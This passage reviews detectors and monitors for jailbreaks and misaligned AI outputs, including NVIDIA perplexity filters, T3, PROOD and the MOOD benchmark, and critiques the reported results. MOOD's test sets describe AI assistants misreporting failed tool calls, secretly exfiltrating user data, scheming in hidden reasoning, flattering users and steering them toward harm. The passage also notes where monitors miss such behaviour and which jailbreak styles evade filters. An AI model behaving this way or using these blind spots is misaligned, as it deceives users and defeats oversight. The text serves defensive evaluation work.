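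The prefix and suffix filter is designed to detect GCG-style attacks. It computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that it detects 49 of 50 GCG attacks with a false positive rate of 0.04%. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the detection rate follows from that choice and could differ on new attacks.

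The other filter divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the filter flags it. With a perplexity of 40, it would score 50 and pass. The filter therefore tends to flag long, fluent prompts, whereas a normal perplexity filter flags prompts with high perplexity. This makes some sense for human-written jailbreaks, which often contain long role-play instructions.

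NVIDIA's filter detects only 31% of the jailbreaks in the company's own data and flags 7.4% of other prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, more than 99% of the filter's alarms would be false. The default threshold is the average score of the jailbreaks, which a few very high scores pull well above the median of 47. Some of the false positives were mislabeled jailbreaks, and many others resembled system prompts. NVIDIA considers the filter generally safe for simple question answering.

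Both NVIDIA filters are for English only, and according to the documentation they produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. In NVIDIA's tests of the recommended set-up, a check took an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU.

ZeroClaw, a program that passes messages from chat channels to language models, has a much simpler filter. According to ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026), the filter is off by default to avoid compatibility problems and unpredictable delays. It sorts characters into classes and measures how predictable the sequence of classes is at the end of a message, without using a language model. It also checks the share of punctuation and looks for mixtures of letters, digits and symbols typical of GCG suffixes.

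In the documentation's sample configuration, the filter examines the last 72 characters and ignores messages shorter than 40 characters, because their statistics are weak. The sample perplexity threshold of 16.5 is not comparable with NVIDIA's because it is based on classes of characters instead of tokens. The documentation advises raising the limit on punctuation if the filter blocks technical text, and leaving the whole filter off unless there is a specific need for it. It gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so users would have to measure both on their own messages.

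## Benchmark tests of detectors trained only on safe prompts

Perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks because their wording is ordinary. Their content may still be unusual, and detectors based on embeddings try to pick this up. Ganguly and colleagues introduced one such detector, T3, in *Trust The Typical*, a February 2026 paper presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The argument for T3 starts from a weakness of guard models, which learn from examples of known attacks. An attacker only has to find a kind of attack that the examples leave out, so the defender has to keep adding examples. T3 instead learns what acceptable prompts look like and flags everything else. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch new ones.

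A detector trained only on safe prompts works only if safe prompts occupy a limited region of embedding space and harmful prompts fall outside it. To support the first condition, the researchers show that 10,000 embeddings of safe instructions lie at nearly the same distance from their mean, like samples in the typical set described earlier. This is weak evidence, because most high-dimensional data, including harmful prompts, would show the same pattern. The second condition is more doubtful, and the benchmarks provide direct evidence about it.

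### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 works as follows:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts and split them at random into two halves. One half is the reference set, and the other plays the part of new prompts.
2. Compute three embeddings of each prompt with three sentence encoders, which are models trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. Scale each embedding to length 1.
3. For each encoder, compute four measures of how a prompt lies among the reference prompts. This gives 12 numbers per prompt.
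4. Fit a density model to the 12 numbers for the safe prompts. The researchers tried a mixture of Gaussians (GMM) and a one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data.
5. Compute the same 12 numbers for a new prompt, and flag it if they are unusual under the density model.

Other researchers had devised the four measures to judge generated images, and *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to detect unusual images. Two of the measures are called precision and recall, but they differ from a filter's precision and recall.

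Each reference prompt has a ball around it that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. Each new prompt has a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. With $m$ reference prompts, the measures for a new prompt $y$ are:

- precision, which is 1 if $y$ lies in at least one reference ball and 0 otherwise
- density, the number of reference balls that contain $y$, divided by $km$
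- recall, the share of reference prompts that lie in the ball around $y$
- coverage, which is 1 if the ball around $y$ contains any reference prompt and 0 otherwise

Suppose embeddings have one dimension, $k=1$, and the reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2 and 4. The balls around the first three have radius 1, and the ball around the last has radius 2. A new prompt at 2.5 lies in the balls around 2 and 4, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4, or 0.5. A new prompt at 9 lies in no ball, so both measures are 0.

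Recall and coverage also depend on the other prompts being tested. If 2.5 and 9 are the only new prompts, each has a ball of radius 6.5. The ball around 2.5 contains all four reference prompts, so its recall and coverage are both 1. Adding a new prompt at 2.6 shrinks the ball around 2.5 to a radius of 0.1 and lowers both measures to 0, so the prompt at 2.5 looks less typical only because a similar prompt was tested with it.

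This could affect the benchmark results. If a test set contains many similar harmful requests and the detector scores them together, the balls around those requests will be small and their coverage low, whether or not they are far from the safe prompts. The detector would not have this advantage in a service that receives one such request among thousands of varied ones.

Removing recall and coverage from T3's four measures raised its error rates on four test sets from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The remaining two measures, precision and density, do not depend on other new prompts. The AUROC was still at least 0.949, so T3 does not depend entirely on recall and coverage.

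The theory in the paper also describes groups of prompts better than single ones. Let $r(y)$ be the density of safe prompts at $y$ divided by the density of harmful ones, and let $\lambda$ be the number of reference prompts per new prompt. If the two kinds of prompt occupy the same region, the average coverage of a large set of harmful prompts approaches

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{harmful}}\big[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\big]$$

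The average coverage of harmful prompts is always lower than that of safe prompts, $1-e^{-\lambda k}$, unless the two distributions are identical. With $\lambda=k=1$, the average is 0.63 for safe prompts. If half of the harmful prompts have $r=0.2$ and half have $r=1.8$, their average is 0.51. But those with $r=1.8$ have an average coverage of 0.83, so they look more typical than safe prompts. As with the typicality test on images, a clear difference between groups may not show which individual inputs are unusual.

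### Results on toxic and hateful text

The researchers report results on 18 benchmarks. Their best-known figures are false positive rates (FPR95) of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two datasets for testing detection of offensive language and hate speech. They report 75.2% and 61.7% for the guard model DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline.

Both sides of this comparison need correcting. The paper defines FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but some of the published values are possible only if the researchers calculated it the other way round. In one test, the published rate of 4.35% equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, and no whole number of the 250 safe prompts gives that rate. In another, the published 22.17% equals 133 of the 600 harmful prompts and can't be a share of the 1,500 safe ones. The figures therefore seem to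 be the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones.

On this reading, T3 misses 2.0% of the OffensEval texts and flags 5% of safe prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example, only about 2% of the prompts it flags would be hostile.

DuoGuard was also not the best baseline. The share of harmful texts missed was:

| Dataset | T3 (OCSVM) | Perspective API | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
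|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 75.2% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% | 61.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 81.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 91.1% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% | 82.3% |

On Davidson, T3 missed about a third as many texts as the Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. It missed slightly more than Perspective on Civil Comments, but had the lowest miss rate on the other five sets. Several other guard models have a published miss rate of 100%, which is little evidence of how well they work. They gave only a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", so there was no threshold between the labels at which to measure the rate. When the researchers used the probabilities behind one Llama Guard model's labels, its miss rates fell to between 49% and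 83%.

T3's results also vary with the set-up. Its rate on RealToxicityPrompts is 16.7% in the main results but 1.6% in the experiment with parts removed. With a larger encoder of 8 billion parameters, its rate on OffensEval was 39.8% instead of 2.0%. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that T3 works well with different encoders.

### Harm, source or style

The harmful texts in these tests are largely posts and comments from the internet, while the safe ones are instructions to an assistant. A detector could separate them by recognising tweets, just as detectors in earlier tests could separate newsgroup posts from film reviews by length or format. Harmless tweets would be a useful control, because if T3 flagged them as often as hateful ones, its score would reflect where the text came from rather than whether it was hateful.

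The over-refusal test best addresses this objection because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that models sometimes refuse, along with toxic prompts that they should refuse. One harmless prompt asks for an analysis of stereotypes about Polish people that corrects any inaccuracies. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25.2% of the toxic prompts with OCSVM, and had an AUROC of 0.911 and missed 22.2% with GMM. DuoGuard had an AUROC of 0.931 and missed 43.5%. Llama Guard 3 had a lower AUROC, 0.891, but missed only 14.8%.

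T3 can therefore detect more than the difference between tweets and instructions. However, the researchers fitted it for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to recognize a particular kind of sensitive but harmless prompt from examples. A developer worried about over-refusal would want to know how often T3 flags such prompts after learning only from general instructions, which this test did not measure.

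Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 detected 44 of the 46 HILL prompts, with an AUROC of 0.98. With so few prompts, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 15%. The safe prompts came from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, so T3 may have detected the student framing rather than the harmful content. Testing it on harmless questions with the same framing would show whether it had.

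T3 failed when the difference between safe and harmful text was subtle. In Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, people chose the better of two responses to the same conversation. No method, including T3, could tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and AUROCs were about 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the data, because many of the chosen responses contain profanity and the two responses are often nearly identical. They conclude that T3 depends on carefully selected safe examples. Yet the paper's appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of four sources of safe prompts for the toxicity and jailbreak tests, while the main text lists only the other three and describes the data as free of toxic examples.

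### Harmful requests in ordinary wording

Even if adversarial prompts have to depart from normal language, as the paper argues, a plainly worded harmful request does not. The researchers tested T3 on six sets that consist largely of harmful requests and questions, and compared it with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances computed from one encoder's embeddings. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | T3 (OCSVM) | T3 (GMM) | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | PolyGuard |
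|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.536 | 0.672 | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.415 | 0.560 | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.828 | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.801 |

On four of the sets, Mahalanobis distance ranked the harmful request as more typical than the safe prompt in about three quarters of pairs, probably because a short, plain request lies near the middle of the safe data, while real safe prompts include long, odd and specialised ones. The simple detectors did better on the toxicity sets, where the nearest-neighbour AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84. However, they missed more than 80% of the harmful texts when they accepted 95% of the safe prompts.

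Ganguly and colleagues take these results as evidence that T3 is a better method. T3 clearly did better in these tests, although it had the advantage of using three encoders and comparing new prompts with one another. But the same results are also evidence against the idea that harmful prompts lie far from safe ones.

Typicality offers a partial defence. Like a run of 100 heads, a prompt can be atypical because it is too close to the centre, and T3's density model can flag unusually high measures as well as unusually low ones. This may partly explain why T3 did so well on AdvBench. T3 may also have benefited from similarities among the AdvBench requests, as described above. The paper does not separate the two explanations.

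Both versions of T3 missed between 78% and 88% of harmful prompts on BeaverTails and XSTest, so neither would be much help there. PolyGuard, which was trained on labelled examples, had a higher AUROC than both versions on four of the six test sets. T3 compares better with PolyGuard at the threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts. For example, T3's OCSVM version missed 45% of harmful prompts on JailbreakBench, while PolyGuard missed 72%.

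Perplexity detects some jailbreaks much better than others. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested it on jailbreak templates used against the model Guanaco-13B and reports an AUROC of 0.963 for a template that dictates how the answer should begin, 0.526 for one called AIM, and 0.008 for one that forbids common refusal phrases. When a jailbreak using the last template was compared with a harmless prompt, the jailbreak had lower perplexity more than 99% of the time. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss these jailbreaks, but one that also flags unusually low perplexity might catch them.

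### Harmless but unfamiliar prompts

A detector that flags departures from a set of safe prompts will also tend to flag harmless prompts that the set does not represent. In one of the paper's examples, the safe data were mathematics problems and the OOD data were questions about philosophy, literature or cooking, and nearly all the methods separated the two well. This is useful for a mathematics tutor that should stay on its subject, but a general assistant would refuse harmless cooking questions if the developer had included too few of them in the safe set.

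Some of the tests reward detectors for flagging harmless prompts. For WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing guard models, the researchers counted a prompt as OOD if it was labelled harmful or adversarial, so a detector was supposed to flag even a harmless request written as a jailbreak. T3 missed 37% to 38% of the OOD prompts in the human-labelled part and PolyGuard missed 77%, but a harmless prompt that a guard model correctly accepted also counted as a miss.

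The tests of transfer to other subjects and languages have a similar gap. T3 was trained without any examples of harmful code requests, yet it had an AUROC above 0.995 on prompts that break safety policies on code, and missed about 1% of them. It did equally well on policy violations in human resources. But the safe prompts in the test were still the general ones, so a detector that flagged all programming requests could have scored just as well. To show that T3 transfers to code, the test would also need harmless code requests.

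For the language test, the researchers fitted T3 to 30,000 safe prompts from OpenAssistant. On harmful prompts in 14 languages, its AUROC with OCSVM stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French, and it beat T3 in German, English, Spanish, French and Chinese. The paper gives no false positive rates for harmless prompts in each language, so it does not show whether T3's consistency comes from recognising harm in every language. The next section describes false alarms on Swahili.

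Ganguly and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on its training data, and that guard models also do badly on unfamiliar subjects. That is true, but a guard model may let an unfamiliar attack through, while T3 is more likely to block an unfamiliar harmless request. The researchers suggest combining T3 with a slower model that judges intent in borderline cases, which would limit the harm from false alarms.

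A developer could also add examples of the missing kinds of prompt. T3 doesn't need many at first, since its AUROC reached about 0.90 on most benchmarks with 1,000 safe prompts. But it is hard to know which kinds are missing for a general assistant.

### Running cost

T3 is fast enough to check a model's answer while the model is writing it. The researchers added it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check the text about every 20 tokens. This increased the time to process 500 prompts from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5%), and the time to process 5,000 prompts from 38.01 to 40.29 seconds (6%).

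When T3 instead checked finished answers in batches of 8 to 64, it took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch. DuoGuard took 41 to 108 milliseconds and PolyGuard took 256 to 374. Llama Guard took 677 milliseconds for a batch of 8.

The vLLM test used a very small model, with 125 million parameters, which makes T3's relative slowdown look large. But T3 had only 1,000 reference prompts in that test, which makes the slowdown look smaller, because search time grows with the number of reference prompts and the main detector had tens of thousands. The experiment measured only speed, so it does not show how accurately T3 judges a half-written answer.

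### Scoring the prompt and the response together

A prompt alone may not reveal what the user wants. A question about how to kill a child could come from a programmer who wants to stop a child process, which is a process started by another process. The model's answer would usually make the meaning clear. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores the prompt and response together.

PROOD is not trained only on safe prompts. The developer gives it a label for the prompts to detect, such as "harmful or illegal", and LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that do not. To make them varied, each has to include a word chosen at random from a list of 1,000 common words. LLaMA 3 then answers every prompt. PROOD joins the embeddings of each prompt and its response into one vector $Z$, fits a Gaussian to each group, and computes the log-likelihood ratio

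$$\Lambda(Z)=\log\frac{p_{\text{label}}(Z)}{p_{\text{other}}(Z)}$$

A high ratio means the pair resembles the examples that fit the label. The developer can add a category by generating examples for another label. PROOD can also update the ratio after each token of the response and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the experiments, it accepted the prompt if it had not reached a decision after 20 tokens.

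PROOD keeps only the variance of each component and the covariance between matching components of the prompt and the response, to avoid estimating a full covariance matrix from 200 examples. On AdvBench, this version had an F1 score of 0.934, while the full-matrix version scored 0.

The main results were:

| Method | AdvBench F1 | AdvBench AUROC | OR-Bench macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOD | 0.934 | 0.979 | 0.927 |
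| COOD | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.891 |
| Cosine distance | 0.731 | 0.801 | 0.744 |
| GPT-4 | 0.784 | – | 0.911 |

COOD is an earlier detector that Tint adapted to prompts. The OR-Bench figure averages the F1 scores for ten categories, with 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts from each. Both kinds come from the same benchmark, as in T3's over-refusal test, so this result is better evidence than the AdvBench result, whose harmless prompts came from a separate dataset. PROOD did only slightly better than simply asking GPT-4.

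Some of the AdvBench figures for the rival methods cannot be right. COOD's published FPR95 is 7.8%, meaning that it flags 7.8% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of attacks. Its AUROC must therefore be at least 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.876, but the published value is 0.821. The figures for cosine distance have the same problem, so the size of PROOD's advantage is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much the responses contribute, because Tint compared different ways of classifying the vectors but did not report the same classifier with the responses left out. Refusals are easy to recognise, so PROOD may partly be detecting the model's refusals of harmful requests. If so, it would help least with successful jailbreaks, where the model does not refuse.

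## A benchmark of monitors facing kinds of failure they were not trained on

A model can behave badly even when the prompt is harmless, for example by telling the user that a task succeeded when it failed. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues released MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that covers failures of this kind as well as jailbreaks. It tests monitors on kinds of failure missing from their training data. The monitors read a whole conversation and score how unsafe or unusual it is. Feng and colleagues wanted to find out whether a guard model catches more of these failures when its score is combined with an OOD score.

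### Why the researchers trained their own guard models

Testing a guard model on an unfamiliar failure requires knowing what it was trained on. Developers train off-the-shelf guard models on very large safety datasets, so outsiders can't be sure which failures are new to them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmarks but 33.8% on newly written prompts. The benchmark prompts may have leaked into its training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, although another guard model, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, scored only 6.5 points lower on them.

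Even a collection of new failures would soon be out of date, because developers would train the next generation of models on it. Feng and colleagues therefore used known failures and left them out of their own guard models' training data. These failures are OOD relative to that data, but not necessarily relative to the pretraining text.

The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. One language model wrote the answers, with instructions on how harmful to be, and another judged how harmful they were. Those judgements determined whether each conversation was labelled safe or unsafe. A separate set of 533,620 general instruction examples is for detectors that need to follow written instructions.

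### The held-out failures

Four of the seven test sets have prompts unlike those in the training data:

- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations), such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools** (1,458), where the assistant misrepresents what its software tools did. In one example, a call to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
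- **Hidden tool calls** (1,488), where the assistant secretly does something the user did not ask for. One user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's data to somebody before answering.
- **Insecure code** (1,998), where the assistant writes a program with a security hole.

The other three sets have ordinary prompts but unusual responses:

- **Scheming** (1,006), where the assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to cause harm without being noticed.
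- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203), where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling** (1,499), where the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour. It advises one user, who wants to return an item without a receipt, to exaggerate and make a scene.

To check that the training data did not contain these failures, Feng and colleagues gave another language model a description of each one and had it flag conversations that matched. It flagged at least 92.8% of the test conversations of every type. In the guard models' training data, it flagged about 1% of conversations or fewer for most types, but 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the model that did the flagging. If the 7.8% were accurate, the training set would contain about 6,600 controlling conversations, which may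 partly explain why the guard models recognise controlling answers much better than any other held-out failure.

The test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor cannot easily detect them from those features. Their format may still give some of them away. By the benchmark's definition, a scheming conversation contains a passage of private reasoning followed by a reply, and a detector could flag that passage regardless of its content. Harmless conversations in the same format would show how much this matters, but MOOD does not include any. Its only harmless OOD conversations are 500 safe ones machine-translated into Swahili.

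### The detectors and how to combine them

The guard models are pretrained language models that the researchers fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers compared four ways of adding information about unfamiliarity:

- **An ensemble** of five guard models, which takes the highest of their five scores. If the models disagree about an unfamiliar conversation, at least one of them may give it a high score.
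- **Perplexity** of the entire conversation under a model fine-tuned only on the safe training conversations.
- **Mahalanobis distance** from the safe training conversations, computed from the guard model's final-layer embedding of the last token.
- **Instruction-tuned scoring**, where a model with no special safety training reads a list of rules and rates from 0 to 100 how well the conversation follows them. In a second version, it rates how certain it is.

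An anomaly score can't simply be added to a guard score, because the scales differ. Mahalanobis distances in these experiments typically lie between 50 and 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore multiply the anomaly score $a(x)$ by a weight $\lambda$ before adding it to the guard score $g(x)$:

$$S(x)=g(x)+\lambda\,a(x)$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. When they use both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, they first put the two on a common scale and average them. They choose $\lambda$ without using any examples of the held-out failures.

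Suppose that $\lambda=0.1$ and the threshold is 8. A familiar safe conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 3 and passes. An unfamiliar failure with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 95 gets 8.5, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model rates it as safe. But the monitor also flags a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language, which has a guard score of −4 and a distance of 130 and gets 9. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ doesn't prevent this, because it uses only familiar conversations.

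The researchers chose the embedding less strictly than $\lambda$, because they compared the options on the held-out failures themselves. They tested six versions of the Mahalanobis detector, using either the pretrained model or the guard model and three ways of combining the tokens. Five versions had an average recall between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly better than the guard model's 38.8%. The last-token version from the guard model reached 44.8%. There is good reason to expect this version to work, since the guard model's classifier reads the last token, but the 44.8% may be somewhat optimistic because of how the embedding was chosen.

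### Recall on each type of failure

The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold lets it flag 1% of the familiar safe conversations. Recall was:

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
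| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

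The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth test set, which makes recall on unfamiliar failures look higher than it was. Without that set, the best combination caught 39.2% of the failures instead of 45.7%, and its improvement over the guard model alone rose from 6.9 points to 7.9.

The improvement comes almost entirely from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling. Every combination in the table caught less than 10% of each kind of tool deception and of the insecure code. According to the paper, the guard model misses most of the tool deception because function calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe". The model therefore learns that conversations with function calls are safe, and applies this even when the call fails and the assistant lies about it.

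The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, with a published average of 37.1%, because its five members gave very similar scores. Rating conversations against written rules did much worse, at 18.2%. The instruction-tuned model sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, which forced the threshold to an extreme value. With five of the six base models, this method caught nothing. That can happen if more than 1% of safe conversations share the worst rating, since the monitor then cannot flag any conversation without exceeding the 1% limit. The method still had the highest recall of any single score on hidden tool calls, at 14.7%. Adding the certainty rating to the guard score raised the published average from 38.8% to 41.2%.

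The ranking of the best combinations is uncertain. On the researchers' own *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, the guard model averages 46.7% recall with Mahalanobis distance alone and 46.5% with both detectors. Nearly all of the difference from the paper's results comes from the missing-tools set, where recall with Mahalanobis distance is 17.4% on the leaderboard and 2.7% in the paper. The thresholds are also imprecise, because 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations is only about 22. The true false positive rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

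The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. In a separate comparison, the guard model's average recall was 33.7% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the combinations reached only 34.9% to 36.0%. At a false positive rate of 2%, the guard model's recall was 44.1%, and the combinations reached 48.2% to 56.3%. The gain is smallest at the strict thresholds that a service with few unsafe conversations would need. The combinations had about the same recall at 1% as the guard model alone had at 2%, so adding a detector raised recall roughly as much as accepting twice as many false alarms on familiar conversations.

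### Which detector helps with which failure

Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens to see why perplexity helped detect sycophancy but not tool deception. A sycophantic answer contains many flattering words, to which a model fine-tuned on ordinary safe answers assigns low probability. In a deceptive tool conversation, only a few tokens are out of place, and averaging over the conversation hides them. In one example, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Most of the text is a standard description of the function and a correctly formatted call.

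Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. These conversations consist largely of repetitive, structured text, which is probably easy to predict, so their low perplexity may have partly offset the guard model's signal that something was wrong. A filter that scored short windows might do better, but the benchmark did not include one.

To study Mahalanobis distance, the researchers reduced the guard model's embeddings to two dimensions and plotted 200 conversations from each test set. For this experiment, the guard model was based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, while the tool conversations and insecure code were far from it. Recall improved most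 on the sets furthest from the line.

This holds only if one measures the improvement relative to the guard model's recall. By that measure, the increase from 0.0% to 3.2% for insecure code is infinite, while the increase from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks is 69%. In percentage points, recall improved most for jailbreaks and scheming, and insecure code remained almost undetected despite its distance from the line. A two-dimensional plot may also misrepresent distances in an embedding with thousands of dimensions.

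The paper gives results for Mahalanobis distance and perplexity only in combination with the guard model, so we can't tell whether the Mahalanobis score failed to mark the insecure code as unusual or a very low guard score outweighed it. If the guard score outweighed it, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever either score was high might catch more.

### Larger models

The researchers repeated the tests with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three sizes of Gemma 2. The published averages, which again include the familiar unsafe conversations, were:

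| Base model | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

With Qwen, every method improved as the model grew, and the detectors added about as much to the largest guard model as to the smallest. The paper emphasises that the smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model more than 20 times its size, 36.7% to 36.0%. That result depends on the scheming conversations, which the small guard model detected better than the large one even without detectors, with a recall of 35.8% against 24.8%. On the other six held-out types, the large guard model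 had the higher average, 29.1% against 27.6%.

The pattern is less regular with Gemma. The 27B guard model was slightly better than the 9B one, but adding both detectors raised its recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. Alternatively, the rule for $\lambda$ may have chosen a weight so small that the anomaly scores hardly counted, which would explain why the combined monitor's results on each type of failure were close to those of the guard model alone. Either way, tests on two families of 2024 models provide limited evidence about much larger ones.

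### More varied training data

Training guard models on more kinds of failure might help them detect new kinds. To test this, the researchers added some of the held-out sets to the training data and measured recall on the others.

Some held-out sets resemble one another, so training on one kind of tool deception helps with the other kind but shows little about unfamiliar failures. The researchers therefore made two comparisons for each type of failure. In the first, called the union, they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six sets added, and counted a conversation as caught if any model flagged it. In the second, called all-but-one, they trained a single guard model with all six sets added. Both can benefit from similar sets, so if the single model does clearly better, variety itself has probably helped.

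For Gemma 2 9B, recall was:

| Held-out failure | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one | Original guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
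| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

More varied data clearly helped with hidden tool calls and scheming, but made little difference or slightly reduced recall elsewhere. With the other base models, only the gain on scheming was consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

However, the comparison probably understates the benefit of varied data. Each of the six models in the union has a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. If the all-but-one model matches the union's recall with fewer false alarms, variety has helped.

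The all-but-one models also had a higher average recall than the original guard model with both detectors, 51.8% against 39.2%. Part of this difference comes from the similarity between the two tool sets. Without those sets, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and the remaining difference comes from scheming. The detectors did slightly better on sycophancy and controlling, and clearly better on jailbreaks. They also needed no examples of any held-out failure, whereas each all-but-one model had labelled examples of six kinds. A developer could use both approaches, but this experiment covered only guard models.

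### False alarms on harmless Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies to safe conversations like those in the training data. On the safe conversations in Swahili, the Gemma 2 9B monitors had the following false positive rates:

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with instruction-tuned certainty | 1.1% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
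| Guard model with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both detectors | 97.8% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance had the best recall of any single addition to the guard model, but by far the most false alarms. A service that blocked every conversation flagged this way would be almost unusable in Swahili. Perplexity raised recall by nearly as much with about a ninth as many false alarms, although a false alarm rate of 10.9% is still high for people who have done nothing wrong.

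The guard model's rate of zero may not reflect an ability to interpret Swahili, since a model without that ability might also classify every conversation as safe. MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't test whether the guard model would detect one.

Feng and colleagues propose that developers check unusual conversations and add the harmless ones to the detector's training data. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Average recall on the unsafe conversations remained at 44.8%.

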